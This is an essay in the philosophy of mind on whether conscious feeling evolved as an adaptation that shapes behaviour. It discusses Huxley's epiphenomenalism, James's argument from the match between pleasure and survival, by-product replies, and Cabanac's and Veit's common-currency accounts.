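# Is Consciousness an Adaptation That Works by Feeding Back on Behaviour?

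## What it would mean for consciousness to be an adaptation

Conscious experience has an evolutionary history, as eyes and kidneys do, but philosophers and biologists disagree about why it arose. Many favour a feedback account, in which an animal acts, feels the consequences as pleasant or unpleasant, and later behaves differently because of that feeling. On this view, consciousness evolved because creatures that felt the results of their actions chose better afterwards and left more offspring than those that did not. Critics reply that the brain could adjust behaviour in this way by itself, with feeling accompanying the process but having no effect on it.

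When someone touches a hot stove, the hand jerks back before the person feels any pain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*. The movement is a reflex that runs through the spinal cord. A 2013 review, *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*, cites experiments in which even anaesthetised animals withdrew a limb from a harmful stimulus.

Laboratory timings fit this order of events, though only roughly. Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023), in *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*, gave brief electric shocks to the soles of forty women, half of whom had the chronic pain condition fibromyalgia, and recorded the response of a shin muscle. The painful reflexes began on average about 96 milliseconds after the shock, though the team looked only between 50 and 150 milliseconds, which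 partly determines that average. Castellote and Valls-Solé (2019), in *Temporal relationship between perceptual and physiological events triggered by nociceptive heat stimuli*, pressed a heating probe to the skin of fifteen people and asked them to note on a fast-moving clock when they felt it. They reported feeling it about 340 milliseconds after the heating began. But the probe took 286 milliseconds to reach its peak of 52 °C, whereas a shock arrives almost at once, so the true gap between reflex and feeling may be much smaller than these figures suggest.

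If the pain is useful, then, it must be because it affects what the person does afterwards, such as running cold water over the hand and taking more care near the stove the next day. In *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010) point out that people born unable to feel pain suffer constant burns, wounds and fractures and, without a protective environment, die very young. This is strong evidence that the whole pain system is useful, but weaker evidence that the feeling is, because these people also lack at least some of the nervous activity that normally accompanies it.

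### Feelings, functions and feathers

A creature has phenomenal consciousness when there is something it is like for it to be in a state, such as having a throbbing hand. This is also called "feeling" or "experience". Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not anyone feels it. Someone who says "I've burnt my left hand" and turns on the tap with their right has access to the fact of the burn.

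In ordinary life, access and feeling occur together, and Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, allow that they may be two aspects of one biological phenomenon. The distinction still matters here, because it is easy to see what an animal gains from having information widely available in its brain and much harder to see what it gains from feeling it. In *Consciousness at sea*, the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich (2025) raises this problem for theories on which the brain broadcasts selected information to all its subsystems. Mikhalevich argues that broadcasting would explain access, but that it is not clear that the broadcast states also become felt.

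Valence is the positive or negative character of a state, such as the badness of the burn or the pleasantness of the cold water. The feedback account depends heavily on valence, because a sensation that was neither good nor bad would not motivate an animal to repeat or avoid an action.

In evolutionary biology, an adaptation is a heritable trait that spread because of an effect that raised reproductive success. A by-product, or spandrel, spread only because it comes with another trait that selection favoured. The redness of blood is a by-product, because haemoglobin spread for its ability to carry oxygen and happens to be red. An exaptation is a trait that later gained a use that selection did not originally favour it for. Feathers may be an example. Mikhalevich gives the standard suggestion that they first spread because they kept animals warm and only later served for flight. Fossils of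 feathered dinosaurs show that feathers are older than powered flight.

A trait's proximate function is what it does within an organism's lifetime, and its ultimate function is the effect for which selection favoured it. A pigeon's flight feathers have the same function in both senses, since they generate lift and selection favoured them for doing so. An ostrich's wing feathers may now serve for display or for managing heat, although its ancestors used theirs to fly. So finding a present use for pain would not by itself show that pain evolved for that use.

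However striking consciousness is, the claim that it is an adaptation seems to need a positive argument. Biologists sometimes presume that complex and costly traits are adaptations, because such traits rarely arise and persist unless they benefit the organism. Mikhalevich doubts, rightly it seems, that this reasoning extends to consciousness, because there is as yet no independent evidence that consciousness is either complex or costly.

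### Four steps and two loops

Written out, the claim runs as follows.

1. Creatures differed in what they felt, or in whether they felt anything, and their offspring inherited the difference.
2. What they felt changed what they did.
3. What they did changed how many offspring they left.
4. So the capacity to feel spread.

The conclusion depends on all three preceding claims. If every animal with a certain kind of brain had the same feelings, selection would have had no differences in feeling to act on. If feelings changed only trivial behaviour, they could have made an animal's life better or worse without affecting how many descendants it had.

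Most of the argument, though, is about whether feeling changes behaviour at all. *How to Live in the Moment*, a 2025 paper on the methods of this research, defines the evolutionary function of consciousness as the fitness-increasing effects for which natural selection favoured it, so consciousness must have effects to have such a function. Mikhalevich adds that a defender of adaptation has to say what consciousness contributes beyond cognition, because biologists can tell, and have told, much the same evolutionary stories about cognition alone. The relevant comparison is between a creature that feels its burns and one that registers and processes the damage without feeling it. Fitch and colleagues require only that conscious processing work better on average, over the long run, than unconscious versions of the same processing. Occasional failures would not make it useless, just as occasional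 illusions do not make vision useless.

"Feedback" here covers two loops, one much faster than the other. The faster one runs within a lifetime, as an act leads to a feeling that influences a later act. *How Accurate Appraisal of Behavioral Costs and Benefits Guides Adaptive Pain Coping*, a 2017 review, describes early experiments in which dogs received painful shocks until they jumped a barrier into a safe compartment. The dogs escaped faster with each new exposure. The slower loop runs across generations. Inherited feelings affect behaviour, behaviour affects reproduction, and reproduction affects which feelings descendants inherit. This loop changes which things hurt and which please, without any individual learning anything.

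*The value of consciousness*, another paper from 2025, clearly states how the loops would fit together. It proposes that selection originally favoured experience because it signals to the animal, roughly, the adaptive value of its states and of the actions that go with them. On this view, the slow loop of selection calibrated the signals over generations, so that injury feels awful and sugar tastes sweet. In the quick loop, the animal can then use these feelings to guide its behaviour without understanding how they bear on its survival.

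A quick loop mainly saves time. Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, counts it as a general function of consciousness that it shortens the time needed to alter a preprogrammed behaviour from many generations to real time. He recognises that this general advantage does not explain why consciousness evolved, which would require identifying the particular job it first did. He suggests that it first made the control of motivation more responsive, through memory, to what had happened to the individual. The dogs plainly learned within their lifetimes, but this speed does not tell us whether they learned because of the pain or because of the nerve signals that came with it.

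### Huxley's steam whistle

The best-known denial that feeling changes behaviour came from the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, a champion of Darwin. Huxley doubted Descartes's view that animals are machines without consciousness, because complex phenomena seldom appear without simpler forerunners, and he expected the same of human consciousness. But in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, Huxley (1874) saw no evidence that animals' feelings cause any of their movements. He compared their consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the work of the engine but has no influence on its machinery. He extended the conclusion to people, arguing that the feeling of deciding to act is only a symbol of the brain state that causes the act, and that we are "conscious automata".

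Huxley's evidence came partly from frogs, which he said could walk, hop and swim as well without consciousness as with it, and partly from a patient of a physician named Mesnet. During his abnormal episodes this man could write a letter, but he seemed to see only what he was touching. Once, while he was writing on the top sheet of a pile, someone pulled the sheet away and he carried on writing on the one below. This happened five times, so the last sheet bore only his signature. He then went back to the top of that page, moved his lips as though reading, and put in corrections where the missing words would have been. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove that the man was unconscious, or that he was conscious.

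Even if he was, the case supports less than Huxley concluded from it. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) distinguishes conscious inessentialism, the view that most behaviour does not require consciousness, from epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness is a by-product of brain activity with no causal influence. Frogs and sleepwalkers are relevant to inessentialism, but Huxley's whistle illustrates epiphenomenalism, which is a much stronger claim. Behaviour that occurs without consciousness does not show that consciousness has no effect when it is present. A defender of adaptation can therefore accept that a great deal of behaviour occurs without feeling, as long as feeling does something useful when it is there.

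Epiphenomenalism has a simple explanation for the burnt hand. Heat on the skin sets off nerve activity, which causes both the pain and everything the person later does about the stove. Pain would then reliably precede caution without causing it, as a falling barometer precedes a storm. On this view, selection favoured the nerve activity, and feeling was a by-product. William James objected in 1879 that this doesn't explain why what feels good tends to match what is good for an animal.

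Philosophers now often put the challenge in terms of zombies, imagined beings that are physically and behaviourally the same as conscious ones but feel nothing. A zombie would snatch its hand from the stove, cry out and avoid the stove the next day, all without pain. Selection acts only through what creatures do, so it could not favour a conscious being over its zombie twin.

### "And then what happens?"

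One way forward is to ask what a conscious state brings about. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had been urging this since 1991, calling it the hard question, which he later contrasted with David Chalmers's "hard problem" of why there is any experience at all. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) sums up the question as "And then what happens?", meaning what does the entry of some content into consciousness cause, enable or modify?

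Dennett thought researchers neglected the question partly because of how they work. They can control a light or a tone precisely, so they start at the senses and follow the signals inwards, and many stop when they reach the brain activity that goes with awareness. The effects of awareness are harder to study because, in humans, almost anything can follow from a conscious thought. He invited readers to imagine climbing a rope with a plastic wastebasket over their heads, which is easy to imagine, and wondered whether a chimpanzee familiar with both objects could imagine it too.

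Dennett denied that experiences have intrinsic felt qualities beyond what the brain represents, and he expected that a full list of the effects of consciousness would leave no hard problem behind. For someone who does not share that view, an answer to his question might concern access alone. If a conscious thought lets a person plan or speak, the cause may be the availability of the information rather than any felt quality. Fitch and colleagues, who propose calling it "Dennett's question" in his honour, want it answered alongside the question of what experience is like, not in place of it.

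They group the proposed answers by the stretch of time that consciousness is supposed to serve. Some proposals concern later learning. The best known comes from Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who link consciousness to an open-ended capacity to form new associations. Others concern choice in the present. An animal may be thirsty, hungry and under threat from a predator all at once, and has to do one thing. Valence might give it a single scale on which to weigh these needs. A third group, which includes Dennett's own view, concerns the past. On this view, consciousness combines part of the recent past into a coherent experienced present.

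The feedback account belongs mainly with the proposals about learning, but the example of the burnt hand suggests that it also needs some backward-looking function. By the time the pain arrives, the person's most recent act is pulling the hand away. A learner that blamed the pain on its most recent act would learn not to pull away from stoves, so the pain has to be attributed to the earlier touch. Fitch has proposed a function of this mixed kind, in which consciousness broadcasts decisions and their outcomes back to the circuits that helped to make them, so that credit and blame can be assigned correctly.

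## The match between feelings and survival

All these proposals assume that feelings have effects. William James thought familiar facts were evidence for this. What damages us usually feels bad and what keeps us alive usually feels good, and James argued that this would be a remarkable coincidence if pleasure and pain had no effects.

### James's argument

James published the argument in *Are We Automata?* (1879), five years after Huxley's lecture, and repeated it almost word for word in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He pointed out that starvation, suffocation, burns, wounds, poison and lack of sleep are all disagreeable, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. He credited the explanation to the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who had suggested that natural selection would in the long run kill off any breed of animal that enjoyed what harmed it. James added that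 an animal that enjoyed suffocating, and put its head under water for that reason, would live for four or five minutes.

Spencer's explanation works only if pleasure in drowning makes an animal put its head under water. If Huxley was right that feelings have no effect on behaviour, an animal could enjoy drowning and still come up for air, because its nerves and muscles would bring it up whatever it felt. It would live as long and leave as many offspring as other animals, so selection could not remove it. Epiphenomenalism therefore leaves it possible that burning might have felt delightful and breathing might have been agony.

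The philosopher William Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, sets the reasoning out in steps, roughly as follows.

1. Encounters with what is good for us are mostly pleasant, and encounters with what is bad for us are mostly unpleasant.
2. If pleasantness and unpleasantness had no effects on behaviour, there would be no explanation for this match.
3. If they do have effects on behaviour, natural selection can explain it.
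4. So the hypothesis that pleasure and pain have effects is better than the hypothesis that they have none.

Robinson is an epiphenomenalist, but he calls the argument formidable. He also separates the match in step 1, that animals mostly like what is good for them, from the fact that they mostly do what is good for them. The second match is much easier to explain, and Huxley could easily have accepted it, since selection can act on the nerves and muscles that produce behaviour.

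James's argument concludes only that one hypothesis is better than another, which protects it from an obvious reply. Karl Popper, who revived the evolutionary objection in the 1970s, argued more simply that a useless mind could not have evolved by natural selection. Mørch points out in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* that Popper's argument assumes useless features do not evolve, which is false, because by-products do. James's argument doesn't need that assumption. He could grant that feelings were a by-product of complicated brains and still ask why bad feelings accompany burns and good ones accompany food.

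James admitted many exceptions to the match, but thought they all involved experiences that were either not vital or not universal. Many people enjoy getting drunk, for example, though it harms them. James cited the physiologist Fick's remark that if rivers ran with alcohol, either everyone would hate it or our nerves would have evolved to cope with it. Breathing pure nitrogen is a vital exception. Someone who does so feels little distress before passing out, because the urge to breathe responds mainly to carbon dioxide building up in the blood. This fits Fick's remark well, since our ancestors hardly ever met air without oxygen. But we would also expect this if selection had shaped only the nerves, with feeling following along.

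The match was one of several pieces of what James called circumstantial evidence. He thought that a large brain is unstable, responding to such slight hints that its behaviour is like a throw of dice, and that consciousness loads the dice in favour of the animal's interests. He noted that consciousness is most intense when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and fades once an action becomes habitual. In *William James, Where All Consciousness Is Motor*, an interview with Richard Marshall, the philosopher Alexander Klein says that for James, consciousness is an adaptation for regulating behaviour, largely by letting us evaluate the consequences of possible actions. That is close to the feedback account. But the argument from the unstable brain has held up less well than the argument from the match. James conceded in 1879 that an unstable brain might act appropriately on average without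 help from consciousness, and a brain that strengthened whichever connections had led to food or safety would do so.

### The polar bear's coat

The standard reply comes from Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*. Polar bears have thick, warm coats, which help them survive in the Arctic. A thick coat is also heavy, which slows the bear down. This is consistent with natural selection, because selection favoured the warmth and the weight came with it. So evolution gives us reason to expect only that a trait either helps survival or is a by-product of something that does. Jackson held that feelings are by-products of very useful brain processes.

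Jackson argued that pain seems to cause our behaviour because the two have a common cause, just as a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. His own example was a Western in which Lee Marvin's fist seems to knock John Wayne's head aside, although the film and projector produce both images.

This answers Popper's version of the argument but only part of James's. We can see why a thick coat has to be heavy, but not why the brain activity that goes with a burn has to come with a bad feeling. Jackson accepted that feelings, as he conceived them, explain nothing and that nobody understands how they fit into the world. He argued that evolution equipped us to understand what mattered for survival, and that the laws that produce feelings did not matter for it. He imagined intelligent sea slugs whose sciences work well in their own surroundings but leave out much that we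 know. That may be a good reason not to expect an explanation of the match between feelings and survival, but the match is just as surprising if feelings do nothing.

### Fear of heights and the pain of gallstones

James thought that some mental traits were by-products, and he had a way of recognising them. Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, builds a new version of the argument on this fact. James's best example was the extreme fear of heights. He observed that people differ enormously in how strongly they have it, and that the harm it does is more obvious than the good. The human body is well suited to climbing, so selection should have given us a level head in high places. A little timidity is useful, but being paralysed by fear on a ledge is not. James concluded that the fear was an incidental peculiarity of the nervous system, like seasickness or the love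 of music. He may have been wrong about heights, since falls kill people, but the example shows that he expected nearly everyone to have an adaptation, and expected it to do more good than harm.

Klein claims that our vital pleasures and pains pass this test and the ones biologists now use. He considers only feelings tied to survival, such as the pain of injury and the pleasure of drinking when thirsty, which are nearly universal. He leaves aside music, drink and other matters of taste.

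They are also complex in Klein's sense, which requires many kinds of feeling whose relations to one another stay the same across occasions and people. Klein illustrates the variety with Grant Allen, whose 1877 book on pleasure and pain James had praised, and who catalogued miseries ranging from bunions and chapped lips to gallstones and frozen feet. He supports the stability with comparisons that hardly anyone would dispute. Passing a gallstone hurts more than having chapped lips, and breaking a leg hurts more than pulling out a hair, in any culture and any century. Biologists regard complexity as strong evidence of selection even when they do not know what a structure is for. Klein's example is the pecten, a comb-shaped structure of blood vessels in birds' eyes, which biologists took to be an adaptation long before they had a good account of what it does.

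Finally, Klein argues that feelings fit the body's condition precisely, in two ways. The worse the harm that the brain registers, the worse the feeling. Each condition also has its own kind of feeling, so a sprain, a fever and a shortage of salt feel different. Klein compares feelings with the triggerplant, an Australian flower with a column that swings up and dabs pollen on a visiting insect. The movement works only because the column has the right length and weight and the petals have the right shape, and only selection could plausibly have produced that fit. Selection could not have shaped feelings this way if they had no effects, so Klein concludes that epiphenomenalism is empirically implausible.

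This is a much better argument than the claim that anything so important to us must have evolved for a purpose. But the marks of adaptation seem to be weaker evidence for feelings than for flowers. Universality is weak evidence by itself, because by-products can be universal too, as the redness of human blood is. It is also unsurprising that a sprain always feels like a sprain. If brain activity causes feelings in a lawful way, the same activity will always cause the same feeling, and different activity may well cause a different one, whether or not the feelings then have any effects.

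A trait can also inherit its complexity and precision from something else that selection shaped. James compared epiphenomenal feelings to a walker's shadow. A triggerplant's shadow swings up with the plant and reaches the insect's shadow at just the right moment, yet selection never favoured the shadow. Everyone agrees that selection shaped the nervous system to register a broken leg as worse than a plucked hair. If stronger activity of that kind always produced a worse feeling, pains would be graded in the same way without anything having to shape the feelings separately.

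Klein could reply that we know how light makes shadows, whereas nobody knows a rule that turns brain activity into feelings. This is true, so the epiphenomenalist is relying on a rule that nobody has found. Still, the argument now depends on whether such a rule exists and how simple it is, not on how many different pains Allen collected.

### The fish's lateral line

*Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness* (Nichols and Grantham, 2000) makes a separate argument from complexity that does not depend on the match. The argument begins from the fact that biologists have often inferred that an organ was an adaptation before they knew what it did. Fish have a row of small sense organs along each side, the lateral line, with channels that open to the water and nerves that connect to each organ. The arrangement is so regular, and must take so many resources to build, that biologists took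 it to be useful before they discovered that it detects currents and pressure waves. There is also some evidence that such an organ can be lost when it stops being useful, as one group of hagfish, which spend much of their time buried in mud, has lost the lateral line.

Nichols and Grantham argue that consciousness has a similar structure. It brings sights, sounds and touches together into one experience, and brain damage can cut off one of these inputs while leaving the others intact. Patients with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess what is there with impressive accuracy, and they still hear and feel normally. Other patients have comparable losses confined to touch, colour or the recognition of faces. So consciousness seems to have many separate input channels, which must take energy to build and maintain and should have decayed if they had no use.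 Nichols and Grantham described such a system in abstract terms to several biologists, who all said they would expect it to be an adaptation.

One objection is that the complexity may belong to the brain and not to the experience. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, suggest that an unconscious system might combine the senses on its own, with the unified experience arising afterwards as a by-product. (This is Zack Robinson, not William.) They point out that complicated systems don't need feeling to work, since most of the time we breathe and blink without noticing. The energy the channels use isn't evidence that the experience is an adaptation either, because the nerve tissue uses that energy.

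Nichols and Grantham foresaw something like this objection, and replied that the objector must first show that there is a second system, distinct from the one that produces experience. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini answer that they need no second system, because there may be no system for consciousness at all, only a brain system that has experience as a side effect. This possibility seems coherent. But if the experience is the activity of that brain system, then selection for the system was selection for the experience, and Nichols and Grantham's conclusion still follows.

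They also acknowledge that their argument is limited because it relies on patients' reports of their own experience and sets aside the kind of epiphenomenalism in which feelings do not affect even these reports. Huxley held this view. Klein thinks James's version is less vulnerable to the objection about the brain, because it concerns a pattern across a lifetime of separate pains rather than the unity of a single moment. It does avoid the suggestion that experience is an undivided whole, since a broken leg in childhood and a toothache forty years later are plainly two experiences. But the pattern across the two might still come from the brain.

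### What a by-product account has to explain

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini propose some conditions for responsibly calling a trait a by-product. The trait must not be so harmful that selection would have removed it. They imagine a species whose bright white horns make it more visible to predators. If the horns could just as well be brown, selection should eventually make them brown. If they can only be white, the colour will last as long as the horns are worth the risk. The trait should also lack either an obvious advantage or a plausible route by which selection could have produced it, and preferably lack both. Finally, there should be at least a hypothesis about what it is a by-product of.

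They think consciousness meets all these conditions. For the last one, they suggest that a law of nature may make either any large enough collection of tightly connected processing units or any powerful enough information processor conscious. They also consider that consciousness may have no function and may have spread by chance, as some eye colours and blood types may have. In that case some people might be zombies of a sort, without consciousness, and the three philosophers readily accept this possibility.

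Their view differs from epiphenomenalism, because a by-product can have effects. The brain's pinkish-grey colour reflects light, for instance, but this does the brain's owner no good. They also mention some tentative evidence against their view. During certain epileptic seizures, people can go on driving or playing the piano, apparently without consciousness, but they do only what is already automatic and seem unable to make new plans. If they cannot plan because they have lost consciousness, then consciousness is useful. The three reply that the seizure may instead disrupt consciousness and planning at once.

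None of this answers James's question. A law that complicated brains are conscious would explain why we feel something when we burn ourselves, but not why it feels bad. Chance is an even worse explanation, because the same accident would have had to give the right sort of feeling to burns, thirst, hunger and exhaustion. So it seems fair to add another condition to those that Robinson, Maley and Piccinini list. Anyone who says that feelings are by-products should say what they are by-products of, in enough detail to explain which brain activity comes with which feeling.

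William Robinson has tried to explain this match without supposing that feelings affect behaviour, most fully in a 2007 article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines his argument. An animal needs sensory systems that can tell ripe fruit from rotten fruit, for example. It also needs a reward system, in which events make the animal continue or repeat whatever led to them. Both systems affect behaviour, so selection can act on both, and it will favour animals in which the taste of nourishing food sets off the reward system. Robinson then proposes that reward events also cause pleasure. If so, pleasure will accompany nourishing food even though the pleasure itself does nothing. The same reasoning applies to harm and displeasure.

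This is the best by-product account of the match so far, because it derives many pairings from one connection. The doubtful part is that connection, since it is unclear why reward events cause the feeling they do and not one like the feeling of a burn. Robinson answers that "pleasure" refers, in any possible world, to whatever reward events cause in consciousness, so they could not have caused displeasure. That may be right about the word, but we can ask James's question without it, by asking why drinking when thirsty doesn't feel like being scalded. Robinson's account leaves far fewer coincidences to explain, but it is not clear that it leaves none.

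James had noticed an account of this kind. In a footnote to the 1879 article he considered breathing, which we hardly feel until something obstructs it. He accepted as a general law that blocking a nervous impulse to move produces a disagreeable feeling, which in suffocation becomes agony. His opponent could then say that the feeling is merely a passive sign that something is blocking the impulse, and that other feelings are passive signs too. James replied, in effect, that we should not generalise from one case, because what holds for breathing might not hold for actions we hesitate over, or for feelings such as hunger and sleepiness that are not connected with any particular movement. He added that breathing might have become automatic through habits acquired under the guidance of feeling over many generations. This reply depended on the idea that acquired habits can be inherited, which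 many naturalists then believed but biologists later rejected.

### Does James assume what he sets out to prove?

Some critics think the argument is circular. Besedin (2016), in *How strong is the evolutionary argument against epiphenomenalism?*, objects that James assumes from the start that consciousness matters to natural selection. That assumption would need empirical support, but epiphenomenalists reply that no observation could provide it, because a conscious animal would behave the same way as an otherwise identical animal without consciousness.

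One part of what James wrote is fairly charged with being circular. He observed that consciousness seems to be more complex and intense in more complex animals, and concluded that it resembles the other organs that help an animal in the struggle for existence. Comparing consciousness to an organ already presumes that it does something, and James admitted that even the observation would be hard to prove.

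The charge of circularity seems wrong when applied to the argument from the match. The match is between what is good or bad for us and what is pleasant or unpleasant, and we can describe it without assuming that pleasantness has effects. Klein notes that Allen made the same point in 1877, when he wrote that we can observe how closely feelings track harm without settling how mind and body are connected. The claim that feelings have effects is used only as a hypothesis that would explain the match. Supposing a hypothesis to see what it would explain is not circular, since most of science works that way.

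A subtler version of the worry is about how we know that the match holds for everyone. Each of us knows it directly only in our own case. For other people we rely on what they say and do, and if feelings cause nothing, a person who secretly enjoyed burns would scream and complain like the rest of us. Jackson replies that we can infer one effect from another when they share a cause. If *The Times* reports that Spurs won, we can be confident that *The Telegraph* reports it too, although neither paper copies the other, because the game caused both reports. An epiphenomenalist can likewise reason from a scream back to the brain activity that caused it, and from there to the pain that this activity also causes. This inference assumes that the same brain activity causes the same feeling in different people, which epiphenomenalists generally accept. So they can't avoid James's argument by doubting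 that other people dislike being burnt.

### How many coincidences?

If feelings did nothing, how surprising the match would be depends on whether the feeling that comes with each condition was settled separately. Take, as a made-up example, ten conditions that matter for survival, such as suffocation, thirst, burns, eating when hungry and resting when tired. If an independent toss of a fair coin settled whether each one came with pleasure or pain, the chance that all ten came out as they have would be 1 in 1,024. If instead a single law tied one kind of feeling to everything the brain registers as harmful and the opposite kind to everything it registers as beneficial, one toss would settle all ten, and the chance of a full match would be 1 in 2.

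The difference matters a great deal for what one should believe. Imagine someone who begins by thinking it equally likely that feelings have effects and that they have none, and suppose for the moment that the match was bound to arise if they have effects. With ten independent tosses, the match should reduce this person's confidence in epiphenomenalism from one half to about one in a thousand. With a single toss, it should fall only to one third. (The supposition is itself in dispute, since the philosopher Joseph Corabi argues that it needs pain to be tied to avoidance in particular, and Mørch replies with a theory on which feelings have their effects in virtue of how they feel.)

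Mørch's discussion shows that two outcomes are too few. A condition might have come with a neutral feeling, or pain might have gone with something harmless and common, such as seeing colours. With three equally likely outcomes for each of the ten conditions, the chance of a full match falls to 1 in 59,049 if the draws are independent, but it is 1 in 3 under a single law with three possible settings. Klein's graded pains give even longer odds under independence. If ten injuries of increasing severity received their intensities of pain at random, the chance of getting them all in the right order would be 1 in 3,628,800. But if one law makes pain either increase or decrease steadily with the brain's measure of harm, the chance is again 1 in 2. In both cases, the very long odds come from assuming independence.

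Mørch also asks whether the match needs explaining. We are lucky that food doesn't taste the way scalding water feels, but luck alone is no reason to look for a cause. When someone wins the lottery, we don't conclude that anything favoured them unless we have reason to suspect cheating. Nor can we explain the match as some cosmologists explain the laws of physics, by saying that we wouldn't be here to ask if things had been otherwise. Creatures that felt pleasure at harmful things and pain at helpful ones would survive just as well if those feelings had no effects, and they could ask too. Mørch seeks an explanation because the match is fairly improbable by chance and a candidate explanation might make it more probable. That reason is strong if there were many independent pairings, and rather weak if there was only one.

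The number of pairings depends on how many separate sources pleasantness and unpleasantness have, not on how many different feelings there are. Nausea, thirst, suffocation and burning feel quite unlike one another, and Klein counts this variety in James's favour, but each coin toss represents only whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. If the unpleasantness of all four comes from a single kind of brain activity, as Robinson's account would suggest, they count as one toss. If each has its own source, they count as four, and a by-product account has to explain why all four came out the same way.

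## Feelings as a common scale for choosing between actions

If the unpleasantness of nausea, thirst and fear comes from one source in the brain, that source might be useful because it would let an animal compare one problem with another. Some philosophers and biologists think consciousness first evolved to make such comparisons possible.

The animal that is hungry, thirsty and hunted at once may need half a litre of water and a few hundred kilocalories, and it may run a one in fifty chance of meeting the predator if it goes to the pool. Litres, kilocalories and probabilities have no shared unit. In 1975 the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that animals must choose between different actions using a common currency, meaning a single scale of value for unlike needs and dangers. Reproductive success could serve as the scale in principle, since water, food and safety all affect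 how many descendants an animal leaves. But no animal can work out its expected number of descendants while a predator is about, so it needs a simpler substitute.

On the common currency hypothesis, the stand-in is how good or bad things feel. The choice takes four steps.

1. The animal's body registers each need and danger, such as an empty stomach or a predator's scent.
2. Its brain turns each of these into a degree of pleasantness or unpleasantness.
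3. For each possible action, the brain adds up the pleasant and unpleasant feelings that the action brings or promises.
4. The animal does whatever has the highest total.

Suppose drinking at an open pool would bring an animal relief worth 6 and fear of a predator worth −5, a total of 1, while eating under cover would bring 3. The animal eats. Some hours later it is thirstier, and the relief would be worth 9. Drinking now totals 4, so the animal goes to the pool, although the predator is as dangerous as before. It switches from eating to drinking once the relief exceeds 8.

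Adding the feelings makes sense only if one unit of fear cancels one unit of relief. If the animal felt the same danger as −10, it would stay under cover when the relief reached 9 and go to the pool only once the relief passed 13. So selection would have had to set the strengths of feelings relative to one another, as well as making burns unpleasant and water pleasant. This requires a closer match between feelings and what is good or bad for the animal than the one that impressed James.

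### Cabanac's treadmill

The best-known version of the hypothesis comes from the physiologist Michel Cabanac, who proposed in *Pleasure the common currency* (1992) that animals and people settle conflicts between needs by maximising pleasure. He complained that biologists who modelled optimal behaviour never explained how animals decide.

He started from the observation that the same stimulus can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on the state of the body. Someone who is too cold enjoys moderate warmth on the skin, and someone who is too hot dislikes it. At normal body temperature, neither warmth nor cold feels especially good or bad. When experimenters asked people to seek the most pleasant skin temperature, the equations that described their choices were practically the same as those for shivering and sweating.

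Cabanac offered a rule for conflicts. Suppose one action improves a feeling from *a* to *A*, and another, which nobody would do for its own sake, worsens a different feeling from *B* to *b*. If the two have to go together, a person will do both when *A* + *b* is greater than *a* + *B*, that is, when the gain, *A* − *a*, is greater than the loss, *B* − *b*.

To test the rule, he and a colleague had people in swimsuits and tennis shoes walk on a treadmill at 3 kilometres an hour in a climate chamber. The experimenters combined five slopes, from level to 24 per cent, with five air temperatures, from 5 to 25 °C. In each of the 25 conditions the walkers separately rated how pleasant the temperature and the exercise were, and the experimenters added the two ratings. In other sessions they fixed the slope and let the walkers choose the temperature, or the reverse. People chose cold air for steep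 slopes and lukewarm air for level walking, and after an hour they had settled in the conditions with the best summed ratings. Experiments with mixtures of sweet and sour, and with discomfort in the chest and the legs, gave similar results.

This evidence is stronger because the ratings and the choices came from different sessions, so Cabanac was not inferring people's pleasure from the same behaviour he used it to explain. But the ratings would also predict the choices if an unfelt valuation in the brain produced both. The conflicts were also mild, and none required people to weigh discomfort against serious danger.

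Animals can't rate their pleasure, so Cabanac measured it by what they chose. This makes it hard to test whether pleasure guides their choices, but we can still test whether the choices are as orderly as a common scale would make them. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience*, describe an experiment in which Cabanac and Balasko made thirsty rats cross a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The rats drank a little more with each increase in the tunnel's warmth or the drink's sweetness. The relationship was smooth enough to predict how much a rat would drink at a combination of warmth and sweetness it had never encountered.

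However, an animal may make orderly choices without an internal scale. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, distinguishes a currency that only describes an animal's choices from one that its brain uses to make them. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they run into, including other slugs' eggs. They do not eat their own eggs while laying them, because laying releases a hormone that inhibits movement of the mouth. We could describe the slug as weighing a meal against offspring, though nothing in it represents the value of either.

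The evidence for an internal scale is better in rats. Spurrett cites work by Shizgal and Conover, who let rats choose between tastes and direct brain stimulation. The rats valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of its parts, as step 3 requires. This doesn't show whether the rats felt the sum.

### Veit's Benthamite creatures

The philosopher Walter Veit has turned Cabanac's hypothesis into an account of when and why consciousness began. In *The role of consciousness in adaptive behaviour*, Veit (2025) argues that the first experiences were simple feelings of attraction and dislike, which arose during the Cambrian explosion around 540 million years ago. Animals were then evolving new appendages, which let them do many more things. Plants did not face the same problem of choosing between actions, because their parts can respond to different conditions at the same time without anything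 like a central decider.

An animal with three possible actions could manage with a separate rule for each pair of actions, since there are only three pairs. With ten actions there are 45 pairs, and with twenty there are 190. A common scale needs only one value for each action, so a new action adds one value instead of a rule for every existing action.

Veit calls these first conscious animals "Benthamite creatures", after Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher who proposed weighing pleasures and pains against each other. He thinks that once animals had this scale, more complicated bodies became worth having, which would help explain why so many new body forms appeared so quickly.

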